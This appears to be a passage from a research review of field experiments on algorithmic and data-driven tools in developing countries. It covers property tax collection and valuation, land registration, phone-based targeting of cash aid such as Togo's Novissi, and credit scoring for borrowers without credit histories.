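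Okunogbe's trial in Monrovia, the capital, tested the two parts separately. In 2014 enumerators went door to door in one district, recording owners' names and photographing their properties. The Ebola epidemic delayed the next step until 2017, when the authority sent notices to the 464 owners of 571 properties. A lottery assigned each property one of four notices. The first was a plain notice that began "Dear Property Owners". The second included the owner's name and a photograph of the building, the third listed the legal penalties, and the fourth included the name, photograph and penalties.

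Of the owners who got the plain notice, 2.2 per cent paid, and the combined notice raised this by 7.6 percentage points. Neither the photograph nor the penalties had a detectable effect alone, though the estimates do not rule out an increase of up to 5 points from the photograph and name. The groups had only about a hundred owners each, so the main result is perhaps ten people paying instead of two. Owners who had received the combined notice were also more likely to pay in the next three years, and Okunogbe calculates in a 2025 revision that the exercise paid for itself within a year.

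A further trial dealt with *q* by sending notices to owners who had paid before and then stopped. Every notice included a name, photograph and penalties, and half added that the property was in the current batch for intensive follow-up. That addition raised the payment rate by 7 percentage points, from 21 per cent. The revenue authority first had to find the owners, and its team located only 728 of the 1,382 properties it looked for, because an address on file could be as vague as "18th Street". Neither trial used a trained model.

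### Tablets for tax collectors in Ghana

In the average Ghanaian district, only 27 per cent of properties have a number on a named street, and collectors deliver only 43 per cent of tax bills. *Technology and Tax Capacity* (Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial with the municipality of Madina, which had built a digital property register from aerial photographs and visits. In 2021 the trial randomly assigned 28 of Madina's 56 collectors a tablet that showed their own location and that of any property on their list. The tablet did not plan routes or estimate what anyone could afford. Each collector had six weeks to work through about 145 bills.

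Collectors given tablets with maps delivered 27 per cent more bills and collected 103 per cent more money than collectors without them (1,685 cedis each, against 829). Surveys of 4,334 households found no change in how people judged the government's honesty, services or ability to enforce the tax. Collectors with tablets worked the same hours but used them differently, spending 63 per cent less time on each delivery and going back to talk to owners and learn which of them had money available. In a mathematical model that Dzansi and colleagues fitted to the trial data, the tablet raises revenue by 77 per cent when collectors can rearrange their days and by 46 per cent when they can't.

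Collectors may have spent some of that extra time on extortion. When asked indirectly, 13.9 per cent of households in areas without tablets thought collectors took bribes or pocketed payments. In areas with tablets, the figure was 11.6 points higher. The International Growth Centre's *The promise and pitfall of technology* adds that the extra bribes came particularly from lower-income households, and suggests that the tablets gave collectors more bargaining power. These figures are uncertain because they record people's impressions of a crime, but careless answers are unlikely to explain a near doubling.

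The result comes from one fairly affluent municipality during the pandemic, although a smaller pilot in 2019 found a 79 per cent gain in revenue. The figures also exclude the cost of building the register. Collectors earned an 8 per cent commission on what they brought in, which gave them a reason to spend the saved hours working. A city that pays collectors a flat salary might raise less revenue.

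### Officials against a formula in Dakar

Of these trials, only Senegal's tested a trained model used by a government. Between 2021 and 2023 the tax administration carried out its first digital property census in Dakar. In 47 of 94 neighbourhoods, chosen by lottery, officials set each property's rental value as they always had, by asking the occupants or using their own judgement. In the other 47, they entered eighteen features visible from the street, such as cladding and the state of the fence, and software calculated the value from these, the neighbourhood and the built area shown in satellite images. In this second group, the researchers later applied a simpler formula that used none of the data the officials had entered.

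The researchers compared valuations of 2,289 properties with those made by assessors. The formula that used the officials' entries reduced the average error by 45 per cent, and the simpler one by 56 per cent. The simpler formula had done slightly worse in calibration, when assessors supplied the features, but it did better in the field because officials had entered many features wrongly. Differences between individual officials accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in error under the old method, against 9 per cent with the formula.

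The table shows the median tax as a share of a property's yearly rental value. The law itself taxes cheap homes less by setting a lower rate for owner-occupiers.

| Properties | Tax under the law | Officials' judgement | Formula with officials' entries | Formula without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest fifth | 4.4% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Most expensive fifth | 8.6% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 6.6% |

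Officials left to their own judgement had made a progressive tax regressive. The evidence suggests that the cause was ignorance rather than bribery. In a test using photographs, where no owner could bribe them, the officials undervalued expensive houses just as they did in the field. They also valued the same house 31 per cent lower if told that its owner was retired.

Like the poverty maps, the formula pulled estimates towards the average. It overvalued the cheapest fifth of properties by nearly a quarter, while officials undervalued them by 17 per cent. Knebelmann and colleagues therefore suggest that a government worried about overcharging the poor could keep officials' judgement for the cheapest fifth and use the formula elsewhere. The government would need a way to identify those properties in advance.

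The size of the gain is uncertain for two reasons. First, the researchers used the assessors' valuations both to train the formula and to judge its accuracy. They got almost the same result when they repeated the comparison on properties left out of the training, and a formula trained on survey answers instead was less accurate but still better than the officials. Second, the officials were temporary staff with four days' training. Experts might have done better, but their daily fee was ten times as high.

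Another trial in Senegal suggests the same. Half of the country's annual tax audits went to firms that inspectors had picked and half to firms that a risk-scoring formula had picked. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, reports that the formula's audits detected 47 per cent less evasion and that inspectors were less likely to carry them out. This formula faced more skilled opponents. It also had no ground truth to learn from, because nobody knows what a firm hides until someone has audited it, whereas an assessor can value any house on request.

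### Searching from the air

In a nationwide programme that began in the late 2000s, Italy's land agency overlaid aerial photographs on its digital maps and found more than two million parcels with unregistered structures, known in Italy as ghost buildings. The work required good maps and patient comparison but no trained model.

*Ghost-House Busters* (Casaburi and Troiano, 2016) compares elections before and after the programme in towns with many ghost buildings and towns with few. Incumbents' re-election rate rose by 4.8 per cent where the programme was one standard deviation more intense, a typical difference between towns. Local spending also rose. Residents who were already paying their taxes seem to have approved of the programme, and they outnumbered the evaders. The comparison assumes that the two kinds of town would otherwise have followed similar voting trends, which is open to some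 doubt because unregistered building was far more common in the south.

Identifying a house does not ensure that its property tax is collected. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Taxes and bricks* reports that uncollected property tax is still heavily concentrated from Lazio southwards, and that in inland areas emptied by emigration the tax on abandoned houses is owed but not paid.

France's tax authority, working with Google and the consultancy Capgemini, used a trained model to find swimming pools on aerial photographs and compare them with the land registry, because a pool raises a home's taxable value. By August 2022 a trial in nine *départements* had found 20,356 undeclared pools and brought in about 10 million euros. That is about 490 euros a pool, while an average pool adds only about 200 euros to a yearly bill, so part of the money was presumably arrears. Press reports that spring put the software's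 error rate at 30 per cent and said it sometimes mistook solar panels for pools. Officials check each detection before the owner gets a bill, so most such mistakes waste staff time rather than lead to wrong bills. The government later extended the search to the rest of mainland France. The figures do not show how many pools the software missed because they were under trees or covers.

In the Brazilian Amazon the offence is clearing forest. Since 2004 the national space institute has sent environmental police frequent satellite alerts of new clearings, though for most of that time its analysts traced the clearings by eye. Clouds hide the ground, so a municipality gets fewer alerts and fewer fines in an unusually cloudy year. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (2023), by the economists Juliano Assunção, Clarissa Gandour and Romero Rocha, uses this as a natural experiment. It shows that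 these municipalities then lost more forest, and that enforcement did not simply push the clearing into neighbouring ones. After 2019 the alerts kept arriving but the federal government cut back on fines, and in the year to July 2021 clearing reached 13,000 square kilometres, the most in fifteen years. In the compliance condition, *p* had held up and *q* had fallen, though cattle and land prices also changed in those years.

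### Who pays, and what comes back

A house is harder to hide from the state than a market stall, whose owner may stop accepting digital payments. So whoever owns the building gets the new tax bill, even if they have very little cash. In Monrovia the tax on the average home is 70 dollars a year, and the first bill usually covers the four previous years as well. That comes to 350 dollars, which owners can pay in instalments, in a country where income per person is under 100 dollars a month.

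The old arrangements were often worse for poorer owners. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and colleagues estimate that before Dakar's reform, fewer than a fifth of owners were in the tax net and weak enforcement made the tax more regressive than the law intended. Kigali's land fees weigh more heavily on cheaper plots, and the city collects only 40 per cent of them. Ali and colleagues calculate that a tax of 1 per cent of value would, if people paid it, raise 19.3 million dollars, nearly ten times current receipts, and spread the burden more fairly. Politicians could undo these gains by granting exemptions. Those under discussion in Rwanda for "low-cost housing" would have left only 5 per cent of owners with any building tax to pay.

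Most of these trials were too short to show whether residents get anything for the money. Households in Madina were no happier with public services after six weeks, and only about a third of people in the average Ghanaian district could name a single recent local project. Longer studies are more encouraging. In *Tax Me, but Spend Wisely?*, Lucie Gadenne (2017) followed Brazilian municipalities that joined a programme to improve their tax administration. They used the extra tax revenue to expand and improve schools, whereas extra grants from the central government had no such effect. Luis Martínez similarly found that in Colombia, revenue from updated property registers did more for schooling, health and water than oil royalties did. One explanation is that people watch more closely how governments spend money raised from their own taxes. Jonathan Weigel's trial in Kananga, where collectors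 went door to door for a flat tax set without a model, supports this. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods became more likely to attend town hall meetings or send the government their opinion of it.

### Titles, drones and land grabs

Being on a tax roll can help people prove that a house is theirs. Hardly any owners in Kananga turned the surveyors away, partly because each owner received a signed certificate of value that is useful for selling or mortgaging the house. A land title also gives its holder a claim against anyone who tries to evict her.

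The best-known evidence on titles comes from the edge of Buenos Aires, where squatters occupied a stretch of wasteland in 1981. The government later expropriated the land to give it to them. Some of the former owners accepted compensation and others fought on in court, so some families got titles while their neighbours did not, for reasons unrelated to the families themselves. Sebastián Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky (2010), in *Property Rights for the Poor*, found that families with titles built better houses, lived in smaller households and kept their children in school longer. They gained little access to credit and earned no more than families without titles. In Benin, a lottery chose which villages would have their fields marked out. Farmers in those villages shifted towards long-term investments such as tree crops, but had not yet grown more food.

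India's SVAMITVA scheme, which began in 2020, uses drones to register village property. Villagers mark the edges of their plots with lime, a drone photographs the settlement, and officials draw a map, which residents can dispute before the state issues property cards. By January 2025 drones had covered about 317,000 villages and states had prepared 22.5 million cards. The government expects the cards to help residents get bank loans and village councils levy property tax, so one survey would provide the basis for both titles and a tax roll. These figures cover surveys and cards, not loans made or tax collected. The Buenos Aires result gives reason for only modest hopes about loans. The scheme also maps only the inhabited part of each village, leaving out the fields from which many families make their living.

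Brazil's 2012 forest law requires everyone with rural land to draw its boundaries in an online environmental registry, the CAR. The registry was meant to show who was responsible for which forest, and an entry is not a title. Jennifer Alix-Garcia and colleagues (2018) studied earlier state registries in two Amazon states and found that landholders cleared less land on registered properties. But anyone can enter a claim, and state agencies have been slow to check them. Claudia Azevedo-Ramos and colleagues (2020), in *Lawless Land in No Man's Land*, found that by 2018 people had entered 11.6 million hectares of public forest as private property, almost a quarter of the Amazon forest that governments had yet to assign to any use. Land grabbers show such entries to buyers as if they were proof of ownership. The registry also keeps a record of each false claim and the name attached to it, which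 allowed the researchers to count them.

The main difference between the two schemes is that neighbours are present when a boundary is set in an Indian village, while in the Amazon the claimant may be alone at a computer. The people who live on the land there may have no internet connection through which to object.

Powerful buyers can profit from accurate records too. Solomon Benjamin and colleagues (2007) studied Bhoomi, the digital land register of the Indian state of Karnataka, in districts around Bangalore. They concluded that the register had made it easier for large developers to find and acquire land, and had raised the bribes that small farmers paid. The fieldwork covered only a few places during a property boom, when land would have changed hands anyway.

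The clearest case of registration leading to eviction is in Cambodia, where a World Bank-backed project issued more than a million titles from 2002. At Boeung Kak lake in Phnom Penh, its teams refused to consider the claims of people who had lived there for years. The authorities treated the area as state land and in 2007 leased it for 99 years to a developer, who filled in the lake. More than 3,000 families left under pressure. The World Bank's Inspection Panel found that the Bank had breached its own policies, and in 2011 the Bank stopped new lending to Cambodia. That August the prime minister set aside about 12 hectares for the families who had refused to leave.

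## Field evaluations of aid targeted by algorithm

In 2020, Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, needed to get money within weeks to people who had lost their work in a lockdown. More than half of its people lived below the international poverty line, and the government had no social registry, a database of households and their living conditions that officials can use to decide who gets aid. The last census, from 2011, had no data on wealth. With help from a team of economists, the government used two trained models to choose whom to pay in the countryside.

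Researchers have tested similar phone-based models in Afghanistan and Bangladesh. All three studies measure how many of the poorest people each method would select, by checking its list against a survey or an official decision. They do not measure whether the money improved anyone's life.

### How Novissi chose whom to pay

The government launched Novissi, which means "solidarity" in Ewé, on 8 April 2020. At first it used no trained model and determined eligibility from the voter register, the only recent list of adults, which covered about 87 per cent of them and gave each person's home area and occupation. Anyone with a voter card could apply by dialling in from a basic phone and answering a few questions. People whom the register listed as informal workers in Greater Lomé, around the capital, received monthly payments in their mobile wallets for three months, about 22.50 dollars for women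 and 20 for men. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) reports about 510,000 recipients in this phase. *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed*, from the poverty research network J-PAL, gives 600,000.

This rule suited people whom the lockdown had stopped from working, but extreme poverty in Togo is worst in rural areas. In November 2020 the government extended Novissi to the countryside with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. The plan was to pay about 60,000 people, and the budget covered 29 per cent of those who registered. The selection worked as follows:

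1. A model had already estimated the wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in Togo from satellite images, after training on household surveys in neighbouring countries. The researchers averaged the squares within each of the 397 cantons, the smallest administrative units, and the government took the 100 poorest.
2. In September 2020 interviewers phoned people who seemed to live in those cantons and completed 8,915 interviews about their households and possessions. They couldn't measure consumption in a 40-minute call, so the researchers estimated it from the answers with a proxy means test.
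3. Togo's two phone companies supplied records of calls, texts, mobile data and mobile money from March to September. The researchers replaced the phone numbers with codes and reduced each subscriber's records to roughly 1,000 features. A second model learned to predict the survey estimates from these features, then gave every subscriber a score.
4. People with a voter card from one of the 100 cantons registered by phone, and the programme sent mobile money to those with the lowest scores.

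Much of the second model's accuracy came from where people made their calls. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.41 with the proxy means test, and a version using only location features reached 0.35. The survey respondents had agreed to let the researchers match their answers to their phone records. But the model also estimated the consumption of everyone else on the two networks, whether or not they had applied for aid. Together the networks had 5.8 million active numbers.

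### How many of the poorest it reached

Aiken and colleagues simulated which 29 per cent of survey respondents each method would select and counted how many of the poorest 29 per cent it missed. Because the two groups are the same size, exclusion and inclusion errors are equal, as in the Sri Lankan test. The team ran the simulation for the 100 cantons, using the phone survey, and for a hypothetical national programme, using a household consumption survey from 2018 and 2019.

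| Method | Error in the 100 poorest cantons | Error in a national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
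| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Proxy means test | – | 37% |

The study's main figures are relative changes, not percentage points. The model made 4 to 21 per cent fewer exclusion errors than the geographic options the government had considered (error rates of 50 against 52 per cent, and 53 against 67 per cent). It made 9 to 35 per cent more errors than methods that need a full registry, which Togo didn't have (50 against 46 per cent, and 50 against 37 per cent). On a second measure, which covers every possible cut-off and runs from 0.5 for random choice to 1 for a perfect ranking, the model scored 0.70 in the 100 cantons and the geographic options scored 0.59 to 0.64.

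The rural column has a weakness, because its ground truth is itself an estimate from a proxy means test. That test explains 48 per cent of the variation in consumption across the country, and a version built only for rural areas explains 17 per cent. The 37 per cent in the last row is a best case, because the researchers built and checked the formula behind it on the same survey. Nationally, a simple rule of paying farm workers first did slightly better than the phone model. The government could have applied that rule using the voter register and the earlier survey, without any phone records.

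### Targeted and universal payment on one budget

Error rates treat all mistakes alike. Missing someone who lives on 50 cents a day counts the same as missing someone just below the cut-off. Aiken and colleagues therefore also used a welfare function, a formula that adds up everyone's gains and gives more weight to those of the poor. A person who consumes *c* dollars a day has a welfare of

−1 / (2*c*²).

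The value of a small extra amount is then 1/*c*³, so a cent for someone living on 1 dollar a day counts eight times as much as a cent for someone living on 2. Economists often assume this weight, and a milder one would make targeting errors matter less.

This invented example uses the formula to compare a targeted programme with a universal one. Of 100 people, 30 live on 1 dollar a day and 70 on 2 dollars. A universal programme splits its budget equally among all 100, while a targeted one splits it among 30. If the targeted programme's model is about as accurate as Togo's, 15 of its 30 recipients are poor and 15 are not. The table gives each option's welfare gain as a share of the gain from giving the budget to exactly the 30 poor people.

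| Option | Budget of 10 dollars a day | Budget of 30 dollars a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 people chosen by the model | 58% | 59% |
| Everyone | 52% | 73% |
| 30 people chosen at random | 41% | 43% |

With 10 dollars, paying only the people on the model's list does more good than paying everyone, because 15 poor people get 33 cents each instead of 10. With 30 dollars, each person on the list gets a dollar, but the last cents of that dollar do less good than the first, and 15 other poor people still get nothing, so a larger budget calls for a longer list. Novissi's rural budget came to about 26 dollars per registrant, or 89 dollars for each of the 29 per cent selected. In the simulations for a budget of that size, every targeting method did more good than universal payment, provided the programme also chose the right number of recipients.

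### Phones, surveys and neighbours

The method came from an earlier test in Afghanistan, where a government programme gave a large package of help to 7,500 of the poorest households. Villagers first ranked one another by wealth, and officials then checked the households ranked poorest for signs of poverty, such as having no adult male earner or no productive assets. In *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2022) trained a model on six months of phone records from 535 consenting households in the poorest villages of one province, using the officials' decisions as the ground truth.

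The phone model identified 42 per cent of the households that officials had judged ultra-poor, compared with 49 per cent for an asset index, 45 per cent for measured consumption and 27 per cent for random choice. The comparison slightly favours the phone model, because the researchers trained it to reproduce the officials' judgements and did not train the other two measures to do so. The three methods mostly made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using any one alone. The phone records did badly at predicting assets or consumption directly, probably because nearly everyone in those villages was poor.

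Bangladesh provided the fullest comparison. In 2023 GiveDirectly and the government paid about 300 dollars each to 22,000 households in the southern district of Cox's Bazar. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, measured the consumption of 5,006 households there and tested three ways to find the poorest 21 per cent:

- a model trained on phone records from all four networks;
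- a proxy means test with 45 household traits;
- meetings of 12 to 25 residents, who agreed on the poorest fifth of their neighbourhood.

Everyone whose phone records the model used here had consented. The phone companies ran the researchers' code themselves, so neither the researchers nor the government handled the raw records.

| Method | Exclusion error | Cost per household screened | Share of the welfare gain from a perfect list |
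|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 48% | $1.25 | 59% |
| Phone model | 68% | Almost nothing | 45% |
| Community meeting | 74% | $2.33 | 39% |
| Random choice | 79% | – | 33% |

The survey easily outperformed the phone model. Adding phone records to the survey didn't help, although it had in Afghanistan. But the programme had about 50 dollars for each household it screened, and a survey visit cost only 1.25 dollars, compared with a median of 4 dollars in earlier research. At 4 dollars a visit, a government with 10 dollars per household would spend two fifths of its budget on visits, and could do more good with the less accurate phone model.

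Aiken and colleagues combine that price with the accuracy they found in Bangladesh and put the break-even point at 15 dollars per household screened. With data from Togo, where the phone model came closer to the survey's accuracy, it is 51 dollars. The Togo figure is somewhat too favorable to phones, because that sample left out households without matching phone records. Of the 95 countries whose cash aid budgets they examined, 66 have more than 51 dollars per household and should use surveys. Ten have less than 15 dollars and should use phones, and the choice for the other 19 depends on whether the results from Bangladesh or Togo apply.

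The community meetings did worst at finding households with low consumption, but the organisers had asked residents for those with the lowest socio-economic status, which is a broader idea. Meetings were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a household headed by a widow or widower than an otherwise similar one, a preference that neither the phone model nor the survey formula showed. In a later survey, people were 35 percentage points more likely to call the meetings fair than the phone method, even though the meetings led to payments of 9 dollars and the phone method to payments of 300. That comparison is rough, since the researchers had told residents almost nothing about how the phone method worked and the payments differed in size and date.

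Satellite images can also replace household visits, without any phone data. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) simulates payments in 34 countries that would cut the share of people living on less than 2.15 dollars a day (adjusted for local prices in 2017) to 1 per cent in each. An algorithm uses household traits to set the size of each payment. The payments total 211 billion dollars a year, four times what they would cost if officials knew everyone's consumption exactly, and 19 per cent of the cost of paying everybody 2.15 dollars a day. In some of the poorest countries, a smaller universal payment that reaches the same target costs little more than targeted payments, because most people there are poor.

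For Togo, the simulation also replaced household traits with satellite images, and the cost rose by 18 per cent, which agrees with the result from Bangladesh. In a programme of that size, payments cost far more than screening, so a government that saved a few dollars per household on visits would lose much more through poorly targeted payments. Images may still be the better choice in a small emergency scheme or in places that survey teams can't reach.

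### People without phones

In Togo's national survey, 85 per cent of households had a phone, but only 65 per cent of individuals owned one. In rural areas, 71 per cent of men owned a phone, compared with 33 per cent of women. Aiken and colleagues found that the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude poor women than poor men, but they checked only household heads with phone records. The model could not score women without phones, and Novissi could not have paid them anyway, because it paid only by mobile money.

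Registration was a further obstacle. About 40 per cent of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and a better model would not have helped the majority who never tried. Of all the people who tried, 72 per cent eventually succeeded, and the average registration took four attempts. These losses overlap with those from missing phones and voter cards, so multiplying them together would overstate the total.

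One answer is to pay people without phones first, assuming they are the poorest. This worked in the Afghan simulation, where 72 per cent of ultra-poor households had a phone, compared with 88 per cent of the others. The phone method did almost as well as the asset index when households without phones came first, but barely beat random choice when they came last. In Cox's Bazar the rule would have been a mistake, because the 4 per cent of households without phones were, if anything, slightly better off. The rule also requires another way to deliver the money, and it gives people a reason to hide a phone.

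### Changing habits and ageing data

People who know that phone use affects aid may change how they use their phones. If low spending on airtime raised the chance of a payment, a trader could let her balance run down for a month or split her calls between two SIM cards. People had little chance to do this in Novissi's rural phase, because the model scored them on calls made before registration opened. Those who bought a new SIM card to register had no past calls and so no score, which may explain part of the 27 per cent of registrations that matched no phone records.

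A programme that runs every year would have no such protection. A complicated model is harder to game than a rule about airtime only because applicants don't know how it works, and that also makes it hard for them to challenge a refusal. In a 2020 paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight proposed a way to make a model hard to game even when applicants know how it works. They estimate how hard each habit is to change and train the model to rely less on the ones that are easy to change. The model might, for instance, give less weight to airtime purchases and more to where someone spends the night. In a field experiment in Kenya, their decision rules did better than ordinary ones. Survey formulas can be gamed too, although research in Indonesia found little sign that people changed what they bought to qualify.

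Predictions also become less accurate as people's circumstances and phone habits change. When Aiken and colleagues used a model or phone records about 18 months old, the share of selected people who were actually poor fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, nearly as large as the model's advantage over choosing by place. About a fifth of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been active a year earlier, so they could not be scored from the older records.

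Household survey data also become outdated. According to research that Aiken and colleagues cite, proxy means tests lose an average of 9 points a year. Updating a phone model is cheaper because it requires a new survey of only a few thousand households (46,600 dollars for 5,000 in Bangladesh), while a proxy means test requires visiting every household again. A government in a hurry may still skip the smaller survey.

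When the Novissi study appeared in 2022, Togo planned to create a digital ID system and a comprehensive social registry that year. A complete registry would let the government use the kind of survey formula that made the fewest errors in the national comparison. J-PAL's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Togo's Emergency Cash Transfer* concludes that phone models should not replace traditional methods when there is enough data and time to use those methods. The models could still help keep a registry up to date. GiveDirectly is working with Malawi's government to fill gaps in its urban registry with phone records, so that it can screen more than a hundred thousand households quickly in a crisis.

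## Loan experiments with borrowers who have no credit history

Togo's government used phone records to find poor people. Lenders use similar records to find people who will repay, and many of these borrowers are poor too. A trader like Amina may repay every loan on time, but a lender who has never met her cannot know that she will.

### Why lenders refuse

Suppose a lender gives 100 traders 10 dollars each for a month, and 20 of them never pay anything back. The other 80 must repay the full 1,000 dollars between them, or 12.50 each, for the lender just to recover its money. In general, if a share *d* of borrowers repay nothing, the lender must charge at least

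*d* / (1 − *d*),

which here is 25 per cent a month. Careful traders may find that too expensive and drop out. The share of defaulters then rises, and the price has to rise again. Economists call this adverse selection. If only 5 per cent defaulted, the lender could charge 5.3 per cent, so a way of spotting bad risks would let it serve everyone else. Interviewing each applicant might work, but on a 10-dollar loan the interview can cost more than the interest brings in.

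Lenders also lose track of people who default. In a country where few people have identity documents, a defaulter can apply again under another name, so the threat of being refused another loan does little to deter her. A fingerprint or ID number prevents this by linking each applicant to her past loans. A score based on phone use estimates how likely people with no past loans are to repay.

### Fingerprints in Malawi

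Giné, Goldberg and Yang (2012), in *Credit Market Consequences of Improved Personal Identification*, tested the identity check without a scoring model. They worked with a government-owned lender that supplied seed and fertiliser on credit to paprika farmers. Its loan officers identified borrowers mostly from memory, but the typical officer had been at the branch for only two years.

The researchers visited 214 farmers' clubs with 3,206 members. They told every club that defaulters would lose access to future loans and that reliable borrowers could get larger ones. In half of the clubs, chosen by lottery, they also took each member's fingerprints and demonstrated that a computer could identify one member by thumbprint. In total, 1,147 farmers took loans, which averaged 117 dollars.

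To see which borrowers responded to fingerprinting, the researchers used repayment in the clubs without it to estimate how likely each borrower was to repay. Two months after the due date, the fifth of borrowers least likely to repay had repaid an average of 66.7 per cent of their loans without fingerprinting and 92.2 per cent with it. Fingerprinting made no clear difference to repayment among the other four fifths.

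Fingerprinting gives farmers who would have repaid anyway no reason to behave differently, but it can deter those who would have borrowed as much as possible, put the fertiliser on other crops and come back the next year under a new name. Among the riskiest farmers, those who were fingerprinted borrowed about 18 dollars less and planted more of their land with paprika, the only crop whose sale proceeds the lender could collect. Either difference could be due to chance, but the fingerprinted farmers also diverted less of what they had borrowed to other crops.

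Loan officers did not seem to know which clubs had given fingerprints and treated both kinds alike, so the change came from the farmers. Malawi had no credit bureau to collect repayment records from many lenders, but the researchers had told farmers that other lenders would be able to look up their history. That prospect was apparently enough to change how the farmers behaved.

Although a lottery decided which clubs were fingerprinted, the size of the gain among the riskiest borrowers is less certain than it appears. Farmers' own traits explained only 5 per cent of the variation in repayment, and adding the place and week of the club visit raised this to 46 per cent. If the clubs without fingerprinting in one place happened to have a bad year, everyone there counted as risky, and fingerprinted clubs nearby with ordinary luck would look as if fingerprinting had helped them. The same effect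 would make fingerprinting look slightly harmful among the safest borrowers, who did repay a little less with it. Across all borrowers, fingerprinting raised the share repaid by the due date by 7 percentage points, which is only just distinguishable from chance. Giné and colleagues estimate that the benefits were 2.3 times the costs.

### Predicting repayment from phone use

Fingerprints help a lender only if it already has a record to match them to. In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, Björkegren and Grissen (2019) tested whether a model trained on phone use could predict repayment by people without such a record. A phone company in South America had moved 7,068 customers from prepaid credit to monthly bills, in effect lending them about 30 dollars a month, and 11 per cent failed to pay. The company had deliberately accepted people with good, bad and missing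 credit records, so the data include customers whom many lenders would have refused.

The researchers turned each customer's earlier calls and texts into about 5,500 features. For example, a monthly cycle in phone use may mean someone earns a salary. The researchers did not use the identity of a customer's contacts, because they were reluctant to judge people by their friends.

The table uses the same 0.5-to-1 scale as the Togo study. Here the score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who repaid.

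| Model | Tested on customers from the same period | Tested on later customers |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau records | 0.51 to 0.57 | 0.55 to 0.58 |
| Phone records, decision trees | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Phone records, regression | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Phone records, decision trees within each week | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Phone records, regression within each week | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The standard phone models lost much of their advantage when the researchers tested them on later customers, because some of what they had learned reflected temporary events that affected everyone who switched at a certain time. The models in the last two rows compare only customers who switched in the same week. This made them less accurate at first, but their accuracy changed less over time.

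Even with a score of 0.63, the model rates a defaulter as safer than a reliable customer more than a third of the time. It can still be worth money to a lender, because the fifth of customers it rated riskiest defaulted 2.8 times as often as the fifth it rated safest. It also worked about as well for the 15 per cent of customers who had no credit file. But the company had chosen people who used their phones more than average.

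The strongest recent evidence comes from Mexico, where Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024), in *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, studied a credit card offered through the delivery app Rappi. None of the applicants had a credit score. A model trained on the repayment records of 136,062 cards scored 0.752 on the same measure, and 0.707 for people who had placed two orders or fewer. An applicant's type of device, operating system and email provider added more to the model's accuracy than her orders did. Scores the lender bought from firms that analyse phone records added very little.

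The researchers also trained separate models for men and women. These would approve 12.3 per cent of the women whom a joint model rejected and reject 4 per cent of the women it approved, with the overall default rate still at about 10 per cent. A lender could not do this in the United States, where credit models may not use gender.

A lender might also prefer customers who pay late and run up charges to customers who repay on time. In an updated version of the study, Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained to predict profit earned the lender about as much as one trained to predict default, so the lender had little to gain in this case from looking for such customers. All these results come from past data on applicants the company had already accepted, and they may not apply to people such as market traders, who may have little in common with people who order dinner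 through an app.

### What the loans do for borrowers

A model can predict repayment well even when the loan does not help the borrower. M-Shwari, which the Kenyan phone company Safaricom and a bank launched in 2012, offers 30-day loans for a fee of 7.5 per cent, or 90 per cent a year before compounding. It scored customers with a simple rule based on their phone and mobile money use. At first, only customers who scored above a cut-off could borrow, which created a natural experiment.

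For *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (2019), Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri surveyed people on both sides of the cut-off almost two years later. About a third of those eligible had borrowed, and they had not borrowed less elsewhere. Among households just below the cut-off, 68 per cent had cut some spending after a setback such as illness or a lost job. The share was 6.3 percentage points lower just above it. The loans had no detectable effect on savings or possessions, which is unsurprising since they averaged 4.80 dollars. Interest came to about 1.2 per cent of borrowers' spending over a year, so the high rate cost most of them little in total.

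In *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) worked with a lender in Nigeria whose app scores applicants on how they use their smartphones. A lottery selected half of 46,937 new applicants for approval whatever their score, unless the app suspected fraud. The rest had to pass the usual threshold. The first loan averaged 15 dollars, at 15 to 22 per cent interest a month.

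Among applicants whom the score would have rejected, those approved by the lottery scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a measure of well-being about three months later, mostly because they were less depressed. This gain is large compared with the effects of much more expensive cash grants. The trial ruled out large changes in income or spending, and bigger first loans brought no further gain. The published version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (2025), reports the same pattern. The model had rejected these applicants because they were less likely to repay, but a loan could still help them.

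About 7 per cent of the loans in the Nigerian study ended in default. By the formula above, a charge of 7.5 per cent a month would have covered the losses even if defaulters repaid nothing. The lender charged two to three times that, and the difference went to running costs and profit. The survey reached only 1,618 people, about 3 per cent of those in the lottery, and three quarters of them were men.

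Another Kenyan study reports much larger gains. From 2018 a digital lender randomly approved some applicants whom its machine-learned score had rejected. *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) compares 5,023 of them with 4,352 similar applicants who stayed rejected. Borrowers' monthly income rose by 20.8 per cent relative to the rejected group, and they became 23.5 per cent more likely to have work. In Devex's *Can a $40 loan change a life?*, the researchers name the lender as Tala and put the typical loan at about 40 dollars.

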